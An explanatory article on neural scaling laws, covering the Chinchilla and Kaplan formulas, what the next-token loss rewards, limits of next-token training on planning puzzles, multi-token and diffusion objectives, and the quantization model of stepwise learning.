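# What scaling neural networks optimises, and which properties it leaves unchanged

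## Parameters, data, compute and the loss they reduce

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training is the process of setting those values from examples. Scaling means using more adjustable values, more examples, more arithmetic, or some mixture of these. Researchers have measured how scaling affects a network's average error in translation, speech recognition and image classification, and above all in language models, which are networks that predict text. The error falls along a curve regular enough that developers fit it on small training runs and use it to plan large ones. It is less settled what the networks get better at as their average error falls.

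### Scoring a sentence by hand

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The score for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The score is 0 when that probability is 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, is the average of these scores over a body of text. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

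Take the sentence "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar", and pretend that each word is a single token. With invented but not absurd probabilities, the scores might look like this:

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| of | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Mongolia | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| is | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Ulaanbaatar | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The total is 14.96, which gives an average loss of 2.99 over the five predictions. Most of it comes from "capital" and "Mongolia", where little of the loss was avoidable, because someone who has read only "The capital of" cannot know which country the writer has in mind. The loss on "Ulaanbaatar" was mostly avoidable, since anyone who knows the capital of Mongolia could have given that word nearly all the probability.

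A network's parameters are its adjustable values, and their number, N, is the model's size. Training processes the text in batches, computes the loss on each batch, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered that loss. D is the number of tokens in the text. When training goes through the text about once, D measures both the amount of text and the length of training.

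Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The usual estimate, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were within about 10 per cent of this estimate. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text.

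### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the final losses with what has become the standard scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the preceding text does not fully determine what comes next. A/N^a is the extra loss of the best possible network with N parameters. B/D^b is the further loss from training on only D tokens, in a finite number of steps. Because the terms add, more data cannot make up for a lack of parameters, so the loss of a small model trained on unlimited text levels off at E + A/N^a.

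The second and third terms are power laws, so each tenfold increase in N or D divides the corresponding term by a constant factor set by its exponent, a or b. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, a tenfold increase in parameters divides the parameter term by about 2.2, and a tenfold increase in tokens divides the data term by about 1.9.

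Chinchilla, the model built to test these results, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its parameter term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163, for a predicted loss of 1.94. Multiplying both N and D by ten, which takes a hundred times the compute, shrinks these terms to 0.038 and 0.086 and lowers the predicted loss by 0.12 nats, to 1.81. The geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token rises from about 14 per cent to about 16. If the formula is right, no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.69, and the hundredfold increase halves the part above that floor.

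The floor, E, is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the coloured dots in a published figure and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss hardly changes, at 1.97, and the predicted loss for the run with ten times the parameters and data is 1.89. The gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor changes much more, from 0.25 to 0.16.

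Two mistakes explain most of the difference. Hoffmann's group averaged the fitting errors instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop before it reached the best answer (one of their lead authors confirmed this). The paper also rounded the fitted data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The worked example above is correct for the published constants, but it is only as reliable as they are. Researchers are still revising the formula itself, and the version in *Skaling* (2026) mostly fits better than Chinchilla's on the same runs.

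### How to split the compute

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained good models of the day in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of each field's data, roughly doubling the amount each time. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. The measured exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35, lower than the 0.5 or 1 that theorists had mostly derived. Halving the error takes four times the data at an exponent of 0.5, about seven times at 0.35, and about 20,000 times at 0.07. Better network designs lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper.

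Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, varied parameters and compute as well as data. They worked mainly with the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, in sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. With ample data, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, while changing the network's depth or width at a fixed size had little effect. As compute C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be more than five times as large and train on less than twice the text. Developers largely built models this way, training GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and MT-NLG (530 billion) on 270 to 300 billion tokens each.

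Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. In the method that is easiest to picture, they trained models of many sizes on the same compute budget and compared the final losses. The small models did worse because they had too few parameters, and the large ones because the budget ran out before they had trained on enough text, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. Across nine budgets, this best size grew as C^0.49. The formula gives a similar result. Substituting D = C/6N and minimising over N makes the best size grow as C^(b/(a+b)), which is close to a square root whenever a and b are close together.

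Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test this, using about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of text from varied sources. They warn that, because Chinchilla was trained on so much more text, its training data may have included some of the test text. They also ran a smaller, cleaner comparison at 10^21 operations, between a 2.8-billion-parameter model sized by their own rule and a 4.7-billion-parameter model sized by Kaplan's. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

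Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's group had gone wrong partly by using one learning rate schedule for all their models. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers usually shrink it gradually over a run. Part-way through a run, before the rate has come down, the loss is higher than a shorter run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length. Using these part-way losses makes training on less text look less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues added that most of Kaplan's models were very small.

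Later work has upheld the Chinchilla result but mostly rejected learning rates as the explanation for its gap with Kaplan's. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to how parameters and compute were counted. A language model contains a table of embeddings, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and Kaplan's group had left it out of both counts because the curves looked cleaner that way. The table is a negligible part of a large model, but it makes up half of the total in a model with about ten million other parameters. As models grow through that range, the count without the table rises faster than the true total, so the best size seems to grow faster with compute than it really does. Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's fitted law, restricted it to Kaplan's sizes and way of counting, and got an exponent for this growth between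 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. When they trained five tiny models as a check, the exponent was 0.49 with everything counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Changes to the learning-rate schedule moved it much less.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's law on two datasets, then removed its discrepancy with Chinchilla by correcting three things: the compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up (the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate rises), and optimiser settings that needed separate tuning at each scale. They found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential. Their account partly overlaps with the previous one, and both agree with Chinchilla.

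The resulting rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. The published constants imply a ratio nearer 70, but a refit by Besiroglu and colleagues brought the formula back into line with the 20 that Chinchilla used. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2 per cent, and refitted the law under each reading. The ratio stayed near 20. They could stop it from staying roughly constant as compute grew by adding a fixed number of parameters to every model or subtracting one, which distorts the counts of small models far more than those of large ones. Leaving out the embedding parameters causes roughly this kind of error.

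*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that twenty tokens per parameter minimises the training loss for a fixed training budget. But developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a smaller one on far more text than this rule suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run.

### When the curve appears

Much of this disagreement depended on details that papers tend to leave out. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers, of which 45 quantified a scaling law, 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 supplied analysis code.

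Whether small models show a scaling law depends on how many hyperparameter configurations researchers try at each size. Hyperparameters are the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate, and a configuration is one choice of all of them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters under many configurations, fitted the standard formula to the best runs at each size, and checked its predictions on models of up to 268 million parameters. With 4 configurations per size, they could see no law, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64 the law was clear but its predictions were poor, and they became accurate only with 256.

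How they counted parameters made little difference by comparison, and all six counts they tried gave a reasonable curve. This need not contradict Pearce and Song, who were explaining how the best model size grows with compute rather than how well the loss curve fits.

Small models need a long search because good configurations are rarer for them. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28 per cent chance of including a good configuration for the smaller model and about a 73 per cent chance for the larger. The regular curve describes the best-tuned run at each size, and an ordinary run can have a much higher loss.

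Even with tuning, the curve can't safely be extended indefinitely. When Lourie and colleagues made several independent fits from small models, the fits agreed near the data but diverged further from it, because their estimates of E varied greatly. E is also one of the two constants that changed most clearly when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Chinchilla.

Suppose the curve holds, and more training lowers the loss on the Mongolia sentence from 2.99 to 2.67. The model could reach that loss by raising the probability of "Ulaanbaatar" from 0.1 to 0.5 and changing nothing else, in which case it has learned a fact about Mongolia. It could also leave "Ulaanbaatar" at 0.1 and raise "of" and "is" from 0.4 to 0.89 each, in which case it only assigns higher probability to two of the most common words in English. The two losses are equal to two decimal places. The scaling law uses N, D and five constants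 to predict the average loss, which does not determine which predictions improve.

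## What the next-token training objective rewards

The average loss leaves open which predictions improve, but it settles what a perfect model would predict. Suppose that after a given stretch of text, the context, token x comes next with probability p(x), and a model gives it probability q(x). The model's expected loss at that point is −Σ p(x) ln q(x), summed over the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) gives

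−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The term −Σ p(x) ln p(x) is the entropy of the next token, a measure of how unpredictable it is. It does not depend on q, so changing the model cannot lower it. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between data and model, which is zero when q equals p for every token and positive otherwise. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy, and a model reaches it only by giving every token the probability with which it occurs.

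Suppose the next token is A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. A model that predicts these probabilities has an average loss of 0.325 nats, the lowest possible. A model that gives A 99 per cent and B 1 per cent has an average loss of 0.470, and one that gives them 80 and 20 per cent has 0.362. All three models would pick A as the most likely token. The overconfident one does worst because its loss is 4.61 nats each time B occurs.

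The loss over a body of text weights each context by how often it occurs. In the scaling law, E estimates the average entropy, and the terms in N and D estimate the average divergence. A network with a trillion parameters therefore has the same optimum as one with a million, but can get closer to it. The optimum depends on the data and on how much preceding text the model receives, since more context makes the next token less uncertain on average. It also describes the source of the text rather than the sample in the training set. A network that memorises its training text can push its loss on that text below the entropy, which is why researchers measure loss on held-out text.

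*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) applies the same split to the adjustment that training makes from a single token, dividing it into the model's error and the noise that arises because the text supplies one sampled token instead of the full distribution p. The error shrinks as models improve, but the noise remains at any scale. In models of 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, this part of the training signal did become noisier as the models grew.

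### Frequency, truth and importance

The objective weights every pattern by its frequency. Learning a pattern lowers the average loss by the pattern's share of the tokens multiplied by the divergence removed on each one. Learning a punctuation habit that affects one token in a thousand, and lowers the loss on each by 0.01 nats, reduces the average loss as much as learning a fact that affects one token in a million and lowers the loss on each by 10 nats. Rare patterns can therefore matter if the model predicts them badly enough, but how the gains divide between common and rare words has to be measured.

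The formula has no separate term for truth. If 90 per cent of the texts that raise some question give the same wrong answer, a model that minimises the loss assigns that answer a probability of 0.9. A small model that has not learned the claim might assign it 0.5, in which case scaling makes the error more likely.

That assumes the context contains no clue to who is writing. Suppose seven-eighths of these texts come from sources that always give the wrong answer, and the other eighth from sources that give it one time in five. The overall error rate is still 90 per cent. A model that can recognise the source gives the error a probability of 1 in the bad sources and 0.2 in the better ones, and its average loss on that token falls from 0.325 nats to 0.063. The model now predicts much better which sources make the mistake, but given the opening of an unreliable page, it also repeats the mistake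 with probability 1 instead of 0.9.

The loss also ignores how much an error would harm a reader. A model that gives a probability of 0.1 to the correct dose in a medical leaflet, and 0.1 to an adjective in a film review, incurs a loss of 2.30 nats on each. Developers can give important text more weight by choosing the training data. Raising medical writing from 1 to 10 per cent of the training text gives it ten times the weight in the average loss, but unlike scaling, this changes the optimum.

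### Web text and the abilities developers want

Most developers want a model that can write software or prove theorems, rather than one that continues random web pages. They train on web text because it is plentiful and contains some code and proofs. While models are weak, almost any improvement in prediction helps with these tasks, since a model that cannot form a sentence cannot write a proof either. As models grow, prediction can improve without making them better at these tasks. Much of what remains to learn in web text is of no use to a mathematician, such as the slang of a fan site, the phrasing of one shop's product listings, or the names of a stranger's friends. Web text also includes research mathematics, but so little that a model would need enormous scale to learn it well from there.

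Suppose, for example, that one token in 100,000 belongs to research mathematics, and that a model loses one nat on each of them because it doesn't know the subject. Learning all of it would lower the average loss by 0.00001 nats. In the Chinchilla example, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the predicted loss by 0.12 nats. A model could make that whole improvement without getting any better at mathematics, though in practice some of what it learned elsewhere would probably carry over. On this argument, we should expect the benefit to rare abilities to stay positive but become small, though we can't tell how small. This is also why developers put so much work into selecting and commissioning training text, which makes the abilities they want more common in the data.

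The opposing view is that predicting text well requires a model of whatever produced the text. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The argument from compression is that a model cannot memorise text it has never seen, so to predict such text it has to find compact regularities, and the most compact account of a record of events may be a simulation of the events. For instance, a model that keeps track of the board will predict the next move in a chess game better than one that only counts which moves tend to follow which.

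Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that falling loss is a testable prediction, but object to inferring new abilities from it, because proponents rarely state in advance which abilities will appear, or at what loss, so no result could count against the claim. This objection is fair to the claim as people usually make it, but a proponent could answer it by naming an ability and a loss beforehand.

Much of the disagreement is about what "well enough" means. At zero divergence, Sutskever's claim is hard to dispute, because a model that gives the right probabilities in every context, including unfinished proofs, must in some sense capture how people write proofs. Real models still have some divergence, and the average does not show which contexts it comes from. The text also reflects its writers' limitations. A perfect predictor of a beginner's exam answers would make the beginner's mistakes, even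 if it could also predict an expert's answers. This is one reason developers then train models on reward.

### When training misses the optimum

Other objections concern the objective's focus on one token at a time. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. A perfect next-token predictor is therefore a perfect model of whole texts, including texts whose authors planned far ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept this but ask whether training produces a good predictor in the first place. They think the best-known objection, that small errors accumulate, misses the main problem. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each token, a 200-token answer has about an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error. But a model with that error rate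 has still learned to predict each step well, and a program that checks its work and backtracks could correct the answer.

Their test is a puzzle about paths. Several separate paths lead from a start node, and the model receives a shuffled list of all the links, the start and a goal at the end of one path. It has to write the path from start to goal. If the paths are S-4-9-2 and S-7-3-6 and the goal is 6, the answer is S, 7, 3, 6. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only one link leads into each node: 6 comes from 3, 3 from 7, and 7 from S.

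In ordinary training, however, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. When it has to predict 3, the 7 is already in its input, so it only needs to look up the link that starts there. This shortcut works for every node except the one immediately after S. Once the model has learned it, the later nodes no longer provide any training signal for tracing the path back from the goal. The model then has to learn the whole backward search from a single token. Because one wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, training gives almost no reward for partial progress. Five steps with ten candidate operations each, for example, would give 100,000 combinations to try.

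Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 large and Mamba (a recurrent network) on 200,000 of these graphs. The models learned their training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about half the time with two branches and a fifth of the time with five, no better than picking a branch at random. Given a randomly chosen first node, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The links and the goal fully determine the answer, so its entropy is zero and all the remaining loss is divergence.

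Training on the same paths written backwards let even the small models solve the puzzle. Another approach was to hide the correct answer during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the links alone. That worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not fit even the training data.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more scale did not help next-token training on graphs with two paths of five nodes each. Accuracy stayed at 50 per cent when either data or parameters increased, within the range tested. Training the model to predict the next two tokens reached 100 per cent with half a million examples. On trees that branch at every node, which removes the shortcut, next-token training improved with both data and size, though predicting more tokens still did better in most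 settings. On a harder logic problem, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4 per cent with next-token training to 87.5 per cent with training on seven tokens at a time. The gain came from training, since all the models wrote their answers one token at a time.

Predicting more tokens does not always solve the problem, however. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), two multi-token designs failed on a graph with five paths of length five, while a model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) attributes weaker results for some rival methods to training on a fixed set of graphs, whereas earlier studies had generated new ones for every batch.

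The puzzle proves that next-token training can miss an optimum the network can represent. It is weaker evidence about ordinary text, where the difficulty of few passages is so completely concentrated in a single token. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) calls it an extreme case and notes that other transformer designs can solve it. A model could also write out the path backwards before it answers, if its training data contained examples of such working. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that novels pose the same problem, because an author may have to plan a backstory before writing a conflict that appears earlier in the text, but they did not test this.

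### Original answers

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests for a milder version of the problem in four tasks with many right answers. In one, a model learns a hidden family graph from examples that list two siblings and then their parent, and has to produce new examples. In another, it has to find triangles in a hidden graph. In the other two, it has to produce shuffled lists of links that form a circle or a line. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, different from each other and absent from the training data.

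The sibling task shows why next-token training might need more data. The efficient method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children, which requires learning only which child belongs to which parent. But the parent comes last in the text, when the model can already infer it from the two siblings. A next-token model therefore tends to learn which children appear together. If each parent has 100 children, there are about 100 times as many of these pairs to learn as parent-child links.

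The researchers fine-tuned Gemma, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, either on next-token prediction alone or on a mixture of next-token prediction and predicting the whole answer at once. Training on the mixture raised the score nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks, and the model copied much less from its training data. They also compared an 86-million-parameter GPT-2 with a diffusion model of similar size, which starts from a fully hidden sequence and fills it in over several steps. The diffusion model scored up to five times higher. Training GPT-2 to predict the whole answer at once gave little or no benefit.

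Scale should help in this case. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the problem as inefficient use of data and expect the gap to narrow with larger training sets. They think the path puzzle, by contrast, would take exponentially more data or compute. In a trial on news summaries, larger models trained to predict many tokens gave slightly more varied summaries at the same quality. Smaller models did not show the effect, and it was not always noticeable on one of the two datasets. The fivefold gains come from artificial tasks designed to bring out the difference.

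### Predicting several tokens in ordinary text

Multi-token prediction adds small output modules, or heads, that predict tokens further ahead, and adds their losses to the usual next-token loss. DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained this way. Its use in leading models is weak evidence that it helps them learn more, because the extra heads also speed up generation by drafting several tokens for the main model to check.

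Teoh trained models of four sizes on the same 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text, with and without three extra heads. He also trained a version whose heads learn to match the model's own next-token probabilities instead of the single token that appeared in the text, which removes the sampling noise from their training signal. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over eight standard tests.

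| Parameters | Next token only | Multi-token | Multi-token, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 47.42 | 46.84 | 46.91 |
| 332 million | 50.79 | 50.38 | 50.46 |
| 689 million | 54.79 | 54.47 | 55.01 |
| 1.2 billion | 56.75 | 56.80 | 57.31 |

Next-token training does better at the two smaller sizes and slightly worse at the largest. With only one run at each size, differences this small are weak evidence for any single comparison, but other work also finds that small models benefit least from multi-token training. In *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean language model, multi-token training on 60 billion tokens gave a slightly lower average than next-token training. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes the benefit of multi-token training to smaller models as limited.

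The ordinary objective gave the lowest next-token loss at every size, as one would expect of models trained for nothing else. Standard multi-token training raised the loss by 0.048 nats at 167 million parameters and by 0.030 at 1.2 billion. The noise-free version raised it by 0.016 at the largest size. Yet even on ordinary text, the model with the lower loss can be slightly less useful. The noise-free model had the highest average accuracy at the largest size, and after further training on code it solved 43.9 per cent of a set of programming problems within 64 attempts, compared with 39.0 per cent for the next-token model.

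### Filling in hidden tokens

Masked diffusion models learn to restore tokens hidden at random in a passage, using the text on both sides. A perfect masked diffusion model would represent the same distribution over texts as a perfect next-token predictor, but the two objectives differ in how quickly training approaches that distribution.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to compare how much compute diffusion and next-token models need to reach the same loss. By the usual method, a diffusion model needed 17.8 times as much. That method scores the model as if it filled in tokens in random order, which it never does in use. The figure fell to 12.8 when the same model was scored in the order it actually follows. A more efficient design that works through the text in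 blocks of 32 tokens lowered the figure to 7.8, and blocks of four lowered it to 3.0. Part of this gain comes from making the task more like next-token prediction, since the two would be the same with blocks of one token.

Scale alone hardly narrowed the gap. Loss fell as C^−0.062 for next-token training and as C^−0.066 for diffusion over the whole passage, where C is compute. Extrapolated, the two curves would meet at around 10^37 operations, while the largest budget in the fit was 10^20. That extrapolation is too long to trust, but it shows how nearly parallel the curves are. For the block designs, the gap remained in a check at three times the largest fitted budget.

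These comparisons assume a steady supply of new text. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), diffusion models overtake next-token models when training makes many passes over a limited dataset. Hiding different tokens on each pass gives the diffusion model new predictions to make from the same passage, so it can keep learning from repeated text long after a next-token model has stopped gaining much. More compute can therefore reverse the ranking of the two objectives when the amount of text is fixed.

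## How many separate learning steps add up to a smooth curve

The loss curve falls smoothly, but the network may still be learning in abrupt steps. It might get slightly better at everything at once, or it might learn a great many things abruptly, one at a time, so that the jumps disappear in the average. Learning one rare fact would lower the average loss far too little to see on a plot. If networks do learn in steps, the scaling law describes how far a network gets down a very long list of things to learn, and we can ask what is on the list and in what order.

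### Learning units in order of use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) base a theory of scaling on the assumption that predicting text takes many separate units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a unit or lacks it. A unit might be a fact, such as the capital of Mongolia, or a routine, such as continuing a numbered list. In their model, networks learn the most useful units first, so a larger network has all the units of a smaller one and more. The share of predictions that use the k-th most used unit, p_k, follows a power law and is proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive constant.

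Suppose that each prediction depends on a single unit, and that learning a unit saves the same amount of loss wherever the text calls for it. Once a network has learned the first n units, its excess loss (the part above the floor) is proportional to the combined share of the units it still lacks:

excess loss ∝ Σ k^−(a+1), summed over k > n, ≈ ∫ k^−(a+1) dk from n to ∞ = n^−a / a

The excess loss therefore falls as a power of n, even though the loss on any single prediction drops in one jump.

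Parameters and data limit n in different ways. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the excess loss falls as N^−a. For data, suppose that a network needs to see at least m examples of a unit to learn it. A training set of D tokens contains about D × p_k examples of unit k, so the network learns the units up to the one for which D × p_n = m. Since p_n shrinks as n^−(a+1), n grows as D^(1/(a+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). This exponent is smaller than a because each unit on the list is rarer than the one before, so it takes more text to supply m examples of it but no more parameters to store it. For a single pass through the text, Michaud and colleagues reach the same exponent by assuming that a unit used half as often takes twice as many steps to learn.

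They also measured a on the Pythia models, a family of open language models trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile. For the six smaller models, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. The seventh and largest did not fit the trend. With a = 0.083, a model with ten times the parameters holds ten times as many units, which cuts the excess loss by 17 per cent. With ten times the data, a model learns about 8.4 times as many units, which cuts it by about 16 per cent. Halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many units, and about 8,500 times as much data.

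The gains are so small because rarely used units together account for a large share of predictions. At this exponent, the most used unit is needed for about 8 per cent of predictions. A network that had learned the million most used units would still lack the one it needed for 30 per cent of its predictions, and learning nine million more would only reduce that to 25 per cent. The same tenfold increase in data therefore produces a large gain in the number of units learned but only a small reduction in loss.

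These figures depend heavily on a. The value 0.083 comes from a plain power law fitted to the losses, like the one Kaplan's group fitted. The Chinchilla formula subtracts a minimum loss first and has a = 0.34. With that value, a model given ten times the data would learn 5.6 times as many units, and its excess loss would fall by 44 per cent.

The theory also implies how to split compute between model size and data. With its two exponents, the Chinchilla rule for the best model size, C^(b/(a+b)), becomes C^(1/(2+a)), which is C^0.48 for a = 0.083 and C^0.43 for a = 0.34. Hoffmann's group measured C^0.49.

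In the theory's original form, n depends only on the scarcer resource, so adding more of the other does not increase it. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since larger networks learn more from the same text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) replaces this hard limit with a smooth one, in which n depends on both parameters and unique text. Further passes over the same text do not increase n, because they add no new rare units. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the theory to explain why a more expressive network design should scale better, since it can learn more units with the same parameters and tokens.

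### A task with 500 known units

Nobody has a list of the units in English, so Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task whose units they chose. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is on, and its position selects one of 500 subtasks. The other 100 bits are random. Each subtask depends on three of these, and the right answer is 1 if an odd number of the three are on and 0 otherwise. If subtask 17 uses bits 4, 31 and 90, and only bits 4 and 90 of those are on, the answer is 0. The network is trained only on inputs and answers, so it has to learn which three bits matter for each subtask.

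The subtasks occurred with power-law frequencies, with a = 0.4, so the most common appeared in about one example in three and the rarest in about one in 17,000. The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on 10,000 to 5 million examples. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. It generally dropped first on the common subtasks, and networks learned more of the rare ones when they were larger or had more training data. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law.

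This shows that the mechanism can work, but on a task that suits it unusually well. Knowing only two of the three bits gives no information about the answer, so a network can't partly solve a subtask, and the task more or less guarantees sharp drops. For most of what there is to learn about language, partial learning still improves predictions.

Even here, some of the measured exponents differed from the predicted ones. The theory predicts that the loss falls with training steps at an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than expected, with learning time growing as p^−0.81 instead of p^−1, but that alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. The limited number of subtasks probably explains some of the remaining gap, since the loss must reach zero once the network has learned all 500, whereas the theory assumes infinitely many.

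### Looking for the units in real text

Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of the Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it fell at several. The derivation assumes one unit per prediction, so it may describe only a minority of the text. A version with several units per prediction could still produce a power law, but it would be hard to refute, because enough small jumps can imitate any gradual curve. The researchers call discreteness their riskiest assumption and concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. Some of the apparent jumps might be noise, because there was only one training run at each size.

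Another difficulty is that the distribution of token losses has only one peak, near zero, whereas one might expect two if every token were either solved or unsolved. Larger models have more tokens in that peak, but these contribute very little to the average loss. Most of it comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats), where the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. The missing second peak is fairly weak evidence against the theory, though, since unsolved tokens need not all have the same loss. A rare word has a higher loss than a common one when the model has no basis for predicting either, and some contexts leave more uncertainty than others even for an ideal predictor.

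To find the units, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently. For each token they computed the gradient, which shows how to change every parameter to lower the loss on that token fastest. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that the same part of the network probably handles them. Many groups made sense, including one whose tokens were numbers that continue a sequence.

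The theory predicts that group size falls with rank at a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is too large to test the prediction well. Chinchilla's exponent would imply a slope of −1.34, which fits slightly better. On the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that groups found this way often do not correspond to recognisable skills.

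### When the loss on each token drops

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, avoided the problem of identifying units by asking only when the loss on each token falls. In over 110 training runs on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, they tracked the loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation text. They fitted each token's history with a sigmoid, a curve that runs flat, drops, and runs flat again:

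loss(t) = low + drop / (1 + e^(s(t − τ)))

Here τ is the token's learning time, the midpoint of the drop in its loss, and s is the steepness. If the loss drops in much the same way for all tokens, how fast the average loss falls depends on how many tokens are being learned at that moment. For example, if 2 per cent of tokens have learning times within a thousand steps of step 10,000, and 1 per cent within a thousand steps of step 20,000, the average loss falls about twice as fast around step 10,000 as around step 20,000.

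In the main run, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. To test the effect of data, they trained a 290-million-parameter model on between 1 and 35 billion tokens. To test the effect of size, they trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. In these two comparisons, t is the amount of data or the size of the model instead of the training step. In all three cases, the learning times had a heavy tail, close to a power law. When the researchers replaced each token's own drop in loss with one average shape and kept only the learning times, they could still reproduce how fast the overall loss fell.

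This supports the claim that the curve's shape comes from when tokens improve much better than the Pythia measurements do. It doesn't establish that learning is discrete, because the formula allows only one drop per token. A token that improves in two stages is fitted with a single broad sigmoid, and Wang and colleagues say they use the formula to pick out the main event in a noisy history. The average shapes also hide differences between individual tokens.

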